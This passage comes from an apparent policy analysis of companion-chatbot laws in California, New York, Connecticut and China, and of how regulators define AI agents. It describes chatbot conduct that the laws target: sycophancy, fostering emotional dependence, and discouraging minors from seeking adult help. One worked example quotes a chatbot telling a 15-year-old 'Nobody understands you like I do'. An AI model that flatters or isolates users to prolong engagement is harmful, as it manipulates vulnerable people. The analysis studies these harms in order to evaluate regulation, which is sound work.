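The July draft also banned "excessively sycophantic" responses. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the primary purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and called it excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. The final law instead mentions "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This is easier to apply, since a reviewer can recognise excessive praise in a single message. But a chatbot can, without praising anyone, confirm a teenager's belief that their classmates are spying on them. That kind of validation drives the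 feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues described.

*A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes the bill as covering outputs that promote isolation from friends and family. However, the final list has no general rule against isolating a child. It covers discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult and encouraging a child to hide their use.

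### The audit

Operators must have an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. They also need one before releasing a modified chatbot if their own assessment shows an increased risk to children. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The law contains two versions of the audit rules, both with this timetable. Which version applies depends on whether a separate bill, AB 1405, takes effect.

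The auditor reports on whether the operator has policies that comply with the law, whether it follows them and how it tested its safeguards. This covers much more than the crisis-referral count that SB 243 requires. But it is still mainly a compliance audit, so an operator could pass while some of its young users were becoming dependent.

The attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause, but that report stays confidential. The final law drops a provision in the July draft that would have given approved researchers access to anonymised audit data. It does require operators to let outsiders report incidents, and it requires the attorney general to set up a public complaints system by 2028, a little like the "yellow card" scheme that Dohnány and colleagues proposed.

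The timing may also leave a temporary gap in protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special protections for them, including the reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacements.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October. It makes it unlawful to provide minors with "unsafe AI companion features", and six of the twelve are particularly relevant to extended-interaction harm:

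- implying that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user
- flattery or sycophancy
- unprompted emotional questions or comments that go beyond a direct response
- using information about the user's health, well-being or personal life from a previous session, or from more than 12 hours earlier
- encouraging the user to keep secrets, isolate themselves or avoid seeking help
- optimising engagement in ways that override safety guardrails

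A chatbot also has a harmful feature if it claims to be human or to have emotions, gives personal opinions or makes emotional appeals, misleads minors about being a machine, promotes self-harm or substance abuse, or produces sexual content. Any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general identifies in regulations also counts.

New York's 2025 law no longer covers a provider that removes unprompted emotional questions, whereas the new law still covers the provider and treats removing them as a way to comply.

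The new law is also much broader than its title suggests. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that communicates in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it covers Product B even if nobody uses it for company. Product C, the shop's chatbot, is exempt only if it cannot respond on topics outside customer service. If it can discuss divorce, for example, it is not exempt, even if most customers ask only about customer service.

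The memory rule is the most direct response to extended-interaction harm in any of these laws, but it also restricts useful and protective uses of memory. A recipe assistant that remembers a teenager's nut allergy from last week is using information about their physical health from a previous session. The rule also has no safety exception like California's. If a teenager mentioned suicidal thoughts on Tuesday, a chatbot that took this into account on Friday would arguably be breaking the law. According to LaCasse, Hochul said at the signing that chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health, but the clause restricts using such information, not storing it.

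New York's law doesn't require operators to assess harm. A chatbot with none of the twelve features could still make a 15-year-old dependent on it by being useful at any hour, and the operator wouldn't have to check whether this was happening.

### Foreseeable capability: AB 1064 and Connecticut

In 2025 California's legislature passed a stricter bill. *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have banned offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsom vetoed it because its prohibitions were so broad that they might effectively ban children from using conversational chatbots.

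The objection has some merit because it is hard to make language models completely predictable. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations with teenagers a year and encourages disordered eating in one of every 200,000. The operator can foresee about 50 harmful conversations a year. AB 1064's test would probably bar the operator from offering the chatbot to teenagers, even if it had worked hard to get the number that low. The same operator might comply with SB 1119, which requires only reasonable measures.

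In the veto message, the governor promised a new bill for 2026. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped the measure after other advocates argued that the legislature should handle the issue. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship. An operator that knows or has reason to believe a user is a minor must have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent listed behaviours. The enacted text does not contain the test that Newsom had rejected, which appears in two accounts of the legislation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, quotes a ban on offering minors a companion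 if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion is capable of listed harms. Tobey and colleagues describe the law in the same way. They also count Connecticut among the states that cover any simulated conversation, but the enacted text has no such provision.

This is easier to satisfy than a foreseeability test, and perhaps too easy. The act doesn't specify which industry standards apply, so companies could keep the requirement low by being slow to develop good ones.

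Connecticut also changed its list, replacing a rule on validation with one on praise, much as California did. The version DLA Piper quotes would have covered "prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires" over accuracy or safety. The enacted law instead covers manipulative techniques intended to prolong the interaction, including excessive praise, feigned distress when the user wants to leave, and outputs designed to foster "inappropriate emotional dependence".

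| Form of harm | California | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Time limits, memory off by default, no encouraging reliance for emotional support | No implied personal relationship, and no use of personal matters from earlier sessions | No manipulative techniques that foster dependence |
| Withdrawal from others | Only narrow rules on seeking help and hiding use | No encouraging self-isolation | No outputs designed to isolate the user from family or friends |
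| Reinforced delusion | Excessive praise or flattery only | "Sycophancy", without a definition | Excessive praise, if meant to prolong use |
| Weakened safeguards | Controls on memory for users aged 16 and 17 | Engagement must not override guardrails | Engagement must not override the listed protections |
| Worsening suicidal crisis | Notice to a parent or direct access to a helpline if the threat is imminent | No promoting or facilitating suicide | A further referral, following clinical best practice, if the user expresses risk again |

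California also requires operators to assess severe psychological harm of any kind, so its assessment could cover a reinforced delusion even though its list of behaviours mostly doesn't cover delusions. Connecticut's crisis rule is the only entry in the table that protects adults as well as minors.

### A chatbot that remembers an exam

Suppose all three laws are in force. Maya, who is 15, tells a companion chatbot one evening that she feels sick with worry about her chemistry exam the next day. When she opens the app the following afternoon, it asks, "How did the exam go? You were so worried last night." The operator knows her age, and her parents haven't changed any settings.

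In California, the operator has probably broken the rule on default settings, because the chatbot used information from one conversation in another. If Maya's parents had turned memory on, the question would probably be lawful. It might also be lawful if she were 17 and the operator had the required controls on memory. Sending the question as a push notification would be a separate breach, unless her parents had allowed notifications.

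New York's rule on old personal information clearly covers the question, because Maya's worry is a personal matter from a previous session. The rule on unprompted emotional comments probably covers it too, because she opened the app without mentioning how she felt. Her parents can't consent to either feature.

The question probably doesn't breach Connecticut's act. It may encourage Maya to keep talking, but asking about an exam isn't obviously a manipulative technique, and the act doesn't restrict memory.

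Suppose the chatbot adds, "Next time you're scared, come to me first. Nobody understands you like I do." Connecticut's list includes prompting a minor to use the chatbot for emotional support, if the aim is to extend the interaction. California's includes encouraging emotional reliance and claiming a special understanding of the child. New York's rule against implying a personal relationship would also apply. However, one such message wouldn't necessarily prove a breach in California or Connecticut, where the law requires adequate measures against these outputs.

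A kind aunt might ask Maya the first question, and most teenagers would probably be pleased that someone had remembered. The second message is worse because it steers her away from other people. Connecticut's law distinguishes best between the two messages. But its list might never apply to a chatbot that asked only harmless questions every afternoon for a year, even if Maya gradually stopped telling her friends about her day.

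### Vagueness and free speech

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." If a student asks a chatbot whether an essay is good, the reply "Yes, the opening is excellent" could be flattery or an accurate answer. The Forum's *SB 5 in Five* makes a similar criticism of the phrase "inappropriate emotional dependence" in Connecticut's SB 5.

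New York's attorney general can write more detailed rules, which should help, but precise rules can also cover harmless information. The 12-hour limit on personal information is the clearest phrase in New York's law, yet it applies to the nut allergy. "Inappropriate emotional dependence" is vague but much closer to the actual harm. Time limits and memory settings that parents can change are a reasonable compromise, because an operator can apply them without deciding whether a particular conversation is healthy.

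The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, an objection from New York employers to an earlier draft of the bill, argued that it would effectively ban minors from useful tools, including educational ones. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* expects Connecticut's rules to lead to age restrictions or significant redesigns for many general models as well as companions. Newsom's worry about AB 1064 may also apply to the newer laws, because a company can avoid most of the duties by excluding teenagers.

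DLA Piper warned that Connecticut's draft rule on beliefs and "factual accuracy" could lead to free-speech challenges under the First Amendment and to claims of political bias. To enforce the rule, a state lawyer might have had to argue that a chatbot was wrong to agree with a teenager about abortion or immigration. New York's ban on outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions could raise a similar problem, because it restricts what the chatbot may express.

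Rules on design should be easier to defend in court, since a limit on memory or session length applies whatever the conversation is about. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court recently blocked a Virginia rule comparable to Connecticut's one-hour default limit on minors' social media feeds. Under California's and New York's laws, if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in force.

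### Cost and evidence

Industry groups opposed both Californian bills unless legislators amended them, for example in the California Chamber of Commerce's *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA AB 2023* (2026). The American Innovators Network argued that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups. The final law partly meets this objection by letting operators use one assessment for several comparable chatbots or reuse one they did for another law. The revenue exemption also spares smaller companies from audits until 2032.

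That exemption is generous, because a company that sells only companion chatbots could have millions of devoted teenage users and much less than $500 million in revenue. It would still have to do the risk assessment, but it would not need an independent audit of it for several years. A threshold based on the number of child users would have suited this risk better.

Another objection is that legislators are acting before anyone has shown that chatbots are addictive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026) acknowledges that the full effects on children are unknown, but notes that many studies and reports describe chatbots as addictive. There is also some evidence of benefits. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily stopping their suicidal thoughts.

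The uncertainty is a good reason to avoid a ban, but it doesn't justify skipping an assessment. California's definition of covered harm doesn't require proof of addiction, and an operator can look for severe psychological harm without deciding what to call it. Good assessments would also produce some of the missing evidence. California's legislators gave up much of that benefit when they dropped researchers' access to audit data and the requirement to consider data from actual use.

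### What adults get

These rules give almost no protection to an adult who talks to Product B every night if the provider has checked their age. But in California, an operator that chooses not to determine users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone, including the time limits and memory restrictions. In New York, the unsafe features are unlawful for any user unless the operator has used an acceptable method to establish that the user isn't a minor, and an adult's own statement of their age isn't enough.

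## Chinese rules: classes drawn by the service offered to the public

China's newest AI rules give adults more protection, at least on paper. Since 15 July 2026, they have prohibited companies that offer AI companions to the Chinese public from aiming to make users of any age dependent. If a company notices a user becoming too dependent, it must remind them that they are talking to AI.

Chinese regulators write separate rules for different kinds of AI service, and China has no general AI law like the EU's. One product can come under several sets of rules at once. The definitions mostly cover services that a company offers to the public in mainland China, so a system that only the company's own staff use is usually outside them, however capable it is.

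### Deep synthesis and generative AI

Chinese regulators issued rules on "deep synthesis" in 2022. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of China's AI regulations, the rules apply to internet services that use AI to generate text, speech, music, images or virtual people, and to companies that supply the technology. They are often called deepfake rules, but this scope is much wider.

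The generative-AI measures followed in August 2023. They cover any service that uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities or research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, according to the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, a set of official answers to journalists' questions.

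All four test products would come under the 2023 measures if they were on sale in China. But the measures wouldn't apply if an employer gave its staff an assistant identical to Product B, the general assistant with memory, even if a lonely employee talked to it every night. This exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to control what the public reads and sees, because an internal tool's output isn't offered to the public. It is harder to justify if the aim is to prevent dependence, because an employee can become dependent on an internal tool too.

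Under both sets of rules, the duty to carry out a security assessment depends on whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that it could spread opinions or stir people to act together. A regulator worried about this will mainly want to know what content the service can produce. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that the generative AI measures required providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" without explaining how to check compliance, and that several months later a standards committee, TC260, set out how to test training data and model outputs for illegal content.

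A test like this can detect a banned slogan but not a user's growing dependence on AI. The 2023 measures included a vague call to combat AI addiction, but Singer and Sheehan found no details on how to do it and no enforcement afterwards.

### What counts as an anthropomorphic interaction service

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services. The law firm City-Yuwa translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

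Article 2 covers AI services that offer the public in mainland China "sustained emotional interaction" that imitates a natural person's personality traits, thought patterns and communication style. This includes emotional care, companionship and support through text, images, audio or video. The Measures do not apply to customer service, question answering, work assistants, education, scientific research and similar services that do not involve sustained emotional interaction.

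The December 2025 draft was broader than the final text. Its definition, published in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), had no exclusions and required only "emotional interaction", without the word "sustained". A shop's chatbot that apologised warmly for a lost parcel might have met that definition, but one apology isn't enough under the final text. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) use continuity to distinguish a single customer service chat from long-term companionship.

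The exclusions add little to the definition, because a service without sustained emotional interaction would fall outside it anyway. They mostly reassure ordinary businesses. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes the Measures as excluding "task-oriented AI applications", but omits the condition that these involve no sustained emotional interaction. Because of that condition, a provider can't avoid the Measures just by calling its product a work assistant, whereas New York's exclusion for products "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency might allow that.

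Product A, the companion app, is clearly an anthropomorphic interaction service. Product C, the chatbot inside another service, is outside the Measures while it talks about parcels, but could come under them if it kept asking about a customer's divorce visit after visit. If Product C is instead a game character that befriends players, the Measures probably cover it, because they don't exclude games. Product D, the agent, is outside the Measures as long as it only manages mail. China has a separate policy on agents, which the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) introduces.

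### A general assistant used for comfort

Product B is again the difficult case, but the wording of Article 2 favours covering it. The article doesn't mention a service's main purpose, its advertising or what most people use it for, and Product B's user gets companionship and support from it every night for four months. A single complaint to a general assistant would hardly be sustained interaction. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) opens with a 27-year-old who loses her temper after someone bumps into her on the subway. If she complained to a general assistant after every bad commute and it remembered the earlier complaints, that might count.

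Product B's provider could reply that its assistant has no persona and so doesn't imitate a natural person. This argument is weak because, as Singer and Sheehan point out, nearly all public chatbots could fit the draft's description, and the final text keeps almost the same words. A better argument would be that Article 2 regulates services, and that the provider's service is help with recipes and spreadsheets, whatever one user does with it. This argument gets weaker as more people use the assistant for comfort and the provider learns that they do.

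Official explanations suggest a narrower target. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology explained the rules by describing the growth of "companion-style AI", according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, which also translates the draft. The incidents Li cited involved Character.AI and Replika, which people use mainly for their characters.

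Singer and Sheehan also doubted that the regulator would apply the draft to every chatbot, largely because this would have hurt China's AI industry by stopping companies from training models on users' conversations without separate consent. But the final text requires this consent only for sensitive personal information in the conversations, so applying the rules to every chatbot would now burden companies less.

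A technical standard could settle the matter. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposed treating a dialogue as emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria:

1. The system has an active capability to recognise emotions.
2. What it recognises affects its replies.
3. It uses a "structured empathetic style".

Product B would probably pass if its model infers sadness from typed messages and responds more gently. Hong's test classifies the dialogue instead of the product, so the rules could cover one conversation with an assistant but not a later one in which the same user asks for a recipe. Classifying by dialogue fits how people use general assistants, but the provider would have to analyse every user's conversations to find out when the rules apply.

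*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), a law journal article on the final Measures, instead proposes amending the definition to cover only services that have a sustained emotional relationship as a main function or feature. This might exclude Product B. The proposal also suggests that the present text has no such limit.

On balance, the Measures as written cover a general assistant that gives a user sustained emotional support over weeks or months. But the officials who explained them had in mind products built for companionship, and the largest companies have acted on that narrower reading. Product B's provider will probably do the same until a standard or a regulator requires otherwise.

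### The duties that address dependence

Several of the draft's strongest duties did not survive, although some of the final ones are stricter.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims of the service | Must not aim to replace social interaction or induce dependence | Same | Survived |
| Pleasing the user | No specific rule | No excessive catering to users that induces dependence and damages real relationships | New |
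| Emotional state | Assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene | Identify risks to users' safety, and respond to extreme emotions | Narrowed |
| Talk of suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Partly survived |
| Pop-up that replies come from AI | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence | On signs of dependence | Narrowed |
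| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours | Softened |
| Leaving | Companionship services must stop when asked | All covered services must stop when asked and must not prolong the conversation | Widened |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives for anyone under 18, and a guardian's consent for other covered services under 14 | Stricter on virtual relationships |
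| Older people | No simulated relatives | Guidance on healthy use and prominent warnings | Loosened |

The change to the rule on emotional state matters most. The draft required a provider to determine how dependent its users were. Article 18 of the final text requires it to act when it "discovers" signs of excessive dependence, so a provider that doesn't look for them may never have to act. Article 10 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to be able to warn users about excessive dependence. That is hard to do without measuring dependence, and the Measures don't specify how to measure it.

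The pop-up may not help much, because Feng and colleagues' interviewees knew they were talking to a machine and still felt that their AI companions made choices. 段 and colleagues are more optimistic, and expect users who know this to be much less likely to become dependent.

Article 18 requires the two-hour reminder for all users, although Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists it among the duties toward users who show signs of dependence. Like the American reminders, it is not triggered by short, frequent visits.

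The new rule on catering to users is the closest thing in the Measures to a ban on sycophancy. Translations differ on how much a regulator would have to prove. In City-Yuwa's version, a provider breaks the rule only if it panders to users and thereby makes them dependent and damages their real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) separates these elements with "or", which would make each a breach by itself. City-Yuwa's reading seems more natural, since almost any popular service might affect someone's relationships, but it would make the rule much harder to enforce.

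The ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors is much clearer. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. A guardian can't consent to a virtual partner for a 17-year-old, though a 17-year-old can use other covered services without a guardian's consent.

Regulators also dropped a right for guardians to have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had objected that a parent could send one email and have years of a 16-year-old's private conversations with an AI companion erased.

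The draft would have banned offering older people chatbots that imitate relatives. The final Measures allow a widow to talk to an imitation of her husband, and the provider only has to guide her on healthy use, warn her prominently of the risks and respond when she asks for help. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the Measures encourage companionship services for older people, more than half of whom live without their children. A ban would have removed some comfort along with the risk, but the final text gives providers a lot of discretion over what counts as healthy use.

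### The security assessment

Providers must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator in any of these situations:

- They launch an anthropomorphic interaction service or add related functions.
- New technology changes the service significantly.
- The service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- There are risks that could affect national security, the public interest or similar matters.
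- Regulators specify another situation or tell the provider to do an assessment.

A companion app with fifty thousand users would therefore need an assessment when it launched, even though it would fall below the thresholds. It is less clear whether small apps that were already running in July need one, because the Measures have no transitional rule for them. A small app that adds nothing new might not need an assessment until it grows.

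Article 23's list of what providers must focus on includes safety measures, training data, the handling of users in extreme situations, protection of minors and older people, complaints, and the number, ages and usage time of users. Just Security notes that emotional dependence isn't a separate item. Regulators could look for it under "safety measures", since Article 10 requires warnings about dependence, or infer it from usage time.

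Usage time is a poor substitute if the provider reports only an average. Suppose an app has 120,000 monthly users, and 6,000 of them go from one hour a night to five while everyone else's habits stay the same. The average rises by only 12 minutes, which could easily pass for ordinary growth.

The draft would have done better here because it required the assessment to cover how the provider had implemented Articles 8 to 20, including the duties to judge users' dependence and intervene. The final list omits that cross-reference. The draft also made a possible effect on individuals' rights and interests a reason for a new assessment, but the final text no longer mentions individuals there.

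Another Chinese procedure, the AI ethics review, may fill part of the gap. Regulators issued rules for these reviews in spring 2026. 段 and colleagues expect anthropomorphic products to need an expert review under the rules, since the list of activities that require one includes some systems that strongly influence people's emotions. For emotional AI, they say, the main issue would be whether the algorithm could harm users' mental health. But the reviews normally take place during development, before anyone has used the product for long.

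### Dependence in the same rules as political control

Even with these gaps, the Measures go further than US law in protecting adults. They name dependence as a risk for users of any age and prohibit providers from causing it on purpose. For adults, American companion chatbot laws mostly require crisis referrals and notices. Just Security also contrasts China's assessments before launch with American enforcement after the fact. California has since enacted a requirement for assessment before release, but only for risks to children.

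辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, attributes the differences between the Chinese draft and California's and New York's laws to two views of the user. In 辛's account, American legislators treat AI as a neutral tool and let adults decide what kind of relationship they want with it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators start from the user's vulnerability and treat the relationship as a matter for society. This fairly describes the duties toward adults, but New York's new rules for minors regulate the relationship directly.

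The same rules also control political speech. Article 8 begins by banning content that endangers national security, incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the official term for accounts of history that the Communist Party rejects) or violates socialist core values. Inducing dependence is fifth on its list of seven prohibitions. Training data must also conform to socialist core values, and the security assessment covers how providers handle that data.

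These aims can conflict. Suppose a user falls into despair after losing their job for joining a protest. Article 13 requires the provider to generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. But if the companion agrees that the user's employer and the police treated them unjustly, its provider might worry about the bans on stirring up confrontation between groups. Changing the subject would be safest for the provider, but it is unlikely to comfort the user.

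Combining the two aims also affects privacy. Providers must register users, collect their age and an emergency contact or guardian, and keep network logs as the law requires. People who confide in a companion therefore give intimate information to a company that must also police political content. Another country could copy the duties on dependence without the rest, since a warning about excessive use doesn't depend on the political rules.

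### Enforcement since July

The largest companies reacted before the Measures took effect. Tencent removed user-made characters from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. On 4 July ByteDance and Alibaba told users of Doubao and Qwen that they would do the same on 15 July, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026). Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million.

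The companies removed the chatbot personas and kept the agents that carry out tasks, so some reports were wrong to describe this as a withdrawal from AI agents. Maynard, in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, explains that Chinese companies use one word, 智能体, for both chatbots with a persona and task-performing software.

The Measures didn't order these closures. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that developers didn't know how to comply because regulators hadn't released detailed standards or implementation plans. Removing the characters was the safe choice. Some users argued that the companies could have checked ages or charged for access instead.

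For people who were already dependent, the closures may have caused the distress that the Measures aim to prevent. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," one user told Fortune (2026). Other users lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives. Doubao let people read their old conversations until 15 October, while Qwen offered no such period, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. Article 20 requires providers to give advance notice, where possible, when they stop a service, but doesn't require them to help users who find it hard to stop using it. A rule that treats dependence as a harm should probably also cover how a service ends.

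Companions remained available elsewhere. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and many smaller apps kept running. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on 15 July, said only that the app "may" require age verification. Users who stayed on Doubao could still confide in its general assistant, which has no assigned character but might offer much the same comfort.

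Officials have mostly acted against content. According to Maynard, Shanghai's internet regulator reported that a campaign against "chaos in AI applications" had removed more than 4.87 million pieces of non-compliant information and over 14,000 user-made chatbots. Those totals don't show whether any chatbot had made people dependent on it. No fine under the new Measures seems to have become public.

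Fines are small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if a violation endangers someone's life or health and has harmful consequences. Two other measures are a much greater threat to a large company. Regulators can order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it.

### Criticism from Chinese lawyers and scholars

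Soon after the draft appeared, the Chinese lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026) wrote in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that its central term, "emotional interaction", might need clarifying. The lawyers 董 and 汪 raise the same problem with the final text. They propose adding a list of typical products, such as AI pets, virtual idols and chatbots that simulate relatives, and excluding game characters that keep to the game and avoid topics such as self-harm.

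They also object that the Measures don't define a provider. Regulators deleted the draft's definition, which was vague. If Product A's company builds its app on another company's model, it is unclear which company must meet the rules on training data. 董 and 汪 would put the main duties on the company that deals with users, because it designs the interaction and profits from longer conversations. The model's developer would have further duties if it knew, or should have known, that the app was for emotional companionship.

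Others are more concerned with how companies will apply the rules. Xin Yanyan, who also wrote the comparison with American law, says in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) that someone still has to turn the principles into product designs an auditor can check. Xin also wants clearer limits on when a platform should intervene in a user's life.

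董 and 汪 criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable people only by age, so a 40-year-old with a psychotic illness gets the same protection as any other adult. They propose that providers assess users' mental condition before turning on highly immersive features, much as financial firms must check whether an investment suits a customer. The results would affect which features and safeguards users get, and users could ask for a person to review the results.

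Such checks would be intrusive, as 董 and 汪 acknowledge, and many people would resent the questionnaire or lie on it. It would also miss anyone who was well when they signed up, and Product B's user might have passed any test on the first night. But the proposal includes a new assessment when a user's behaviour changes markedly, which would be more useful for harm from extended interaction.

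## "Agent": a type most laws do not define

Few laws treat agents as a separate type of product. *Mind The Gap* found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations. Regulators instead rely on broader categories, such as "AI system", or on categories meant for something else, such as "companion chatbot". China's companion rules, for example, don't cover an agent that only manages someone's mail.

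### What separates an agent from a chatbot

A simple chatbot's model responds once to each user message. An agent runs its model in a loop. The model writes text, and the surrounding software treats part of it as a command (such as "send this email"), carries it out, and returns the result to the model as new input. The loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

Suppose a user asks Product D, the agent, to keep their evenings free and cut their spending. It might read the calendar, find a gym membership, look up the cancellation terms and write to the gym. This takes many steps, and a mistake in the first can affect all the rest. It also takes tools, since an assistant without them could only suggest what to write.

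The user gave Product D access to their mail and bank account in the first week, and it still has that access in the fifth. A timer or an incoming email can also start it without a new instruction, while the user is asleep.

The boundary between assistants and agents isn't sharp. Many general assistants can search the web, so Product B, the general assistant with memory, already has a tool of sorts. But an agent's permissions are a better guide to the damage it can do than the size of its model. *Mind The Gap* points out that a huge model used only to generate text has no agency, while a smaller, older model running in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal. The computing-power thresholds in EU and US law can't capture this difference.

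### Official definitions compared

Several public bodies have described agents in guidance and reports. China published its guidelines in May 2026, after *Mind The Gap* came out, and the news agency UNB quotes the definition in them.

| Text | What makes something an agent, or "agentic" | Does it cover Product D working alone? |
|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Coordinating several agents to reach a larger goal | As an "AI agent", but not as "agentic AI" |
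| European Commission's report on the agentic AI landscape | Several agents that each do part of a task | No |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Language models combined with tools, able to plan, act and learn | Probably |
| New Zealand's guidance for businesses | Doing tasks for a user by designing a workflow and using tools | Yes |
| New South Wales's guidance for government | Pursuing a goal, acting, and adapting continuously through learning | Yes, if using memory counts as learning |
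| China's guidelines | Autonomous perception, memory, decisions, interaction and execution | Yes |

Agents have no separate definition in the other official frameworks in *Mind The Gap*, which include the EU AI Act, the OECD's principles and the risk framework of the US standards body NIST. The study covers Singapore's general AI framework from 2020, but Singapore issued a framework specifically for agentic AI in January 2026, according to the University of Hong Kong's note *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026).

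### Are the definitions too broad and too narrow?

*Mind The Gap* concludes that the frameworks are both overbroad and underinclusive. The two European descriptions that require several agents are too narrow. Product D would meet both if its provider split the work among three agents, but its power over the user's bank account would be the same.

The criticism that definitions are too broad is fair for the EU's "AI system", which covers spam filters as well as agents. *Mind The Gap* also attributes this breadth to words such as "reason" and "decide", which could describe almost any language model. That is less of a problem for New Zealand's definition, which requires using tools to carry out tasks and so excludes a model that only writes text. The criticism is therefore more accurate for the frameworks as a group than for each one individually.

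*Mind The Gap* also calls the frameworks too narrow because they don't address the engineering decisions that determine an agent's risk, such as which tools it can use. That is a lot to expect of a definition, which only has to identify the product. A separate assessment duty could require the provider to examine the agent's permissions, but most of the definitions in the table come from guidance, which doesn't create a binding duty of that kind.

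The study's proposed definition also has a flaw. It describes an agent as pursuing goals through multi-step actions and tools, with minimal human intervention, while "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". If a court read the quoted words as a condition, an agent that broke through its guardrails would no longer meet the definition.

*Mind The Gap* is more convincing when it explains that most deployed agents don't learn in the technical sense. The model stays fixed, and the software stores text about past events and feeds it back to the model. The paper warns that a law triggered by "learning" would require new assessments of a system that hasn't changed. But an agent with five weeks of notes about its user can behave quite differently from one with none, so a new assessment might still be worthwhile.

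### How the EU AI Act covers agents

In 2025 the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky asked the European Commission to clarify its position on agents, warning that the Act's definition of an AI system might not cover their autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, 2025). By May 2026 the Commission had updated its published answer to confirm that the Act covers agents (ECIJA, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA*, 2026).

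The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and usually has some kind of interface, which makes the whole product an AI system. The rules for models and the rules for systems therefore both apply. The Commission still describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

Lagodinsky's concern seems answerable, since Article 3(1) includes decisions that influence virtual environments, such as cancelling a subscription online. The duties are a harder problem, because an agent's provider needs a risk management process only if the agent is high-risk. Any agent that deals with people must still disclose that it is AI, and the ban on harmful manipulation applies to it.

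The model an agent runs on may bring more duties. When deciding whether to designate a model as a systemic risk, the Commission can consider its autonomy and use of tools, so it could designate a model trained with less computing power than the threshold. Without such designations, many agents will run on models that are not classed as systemic risks.

Responsibility for an agent's risks is therefore split. The model's provider can test how well the model plans, but it doesn't know which accounts other companies will connect to the model. Product D's provider chooses the tools, permissions and memory, but it depends on the model's provider for information about the model's weaknesses.

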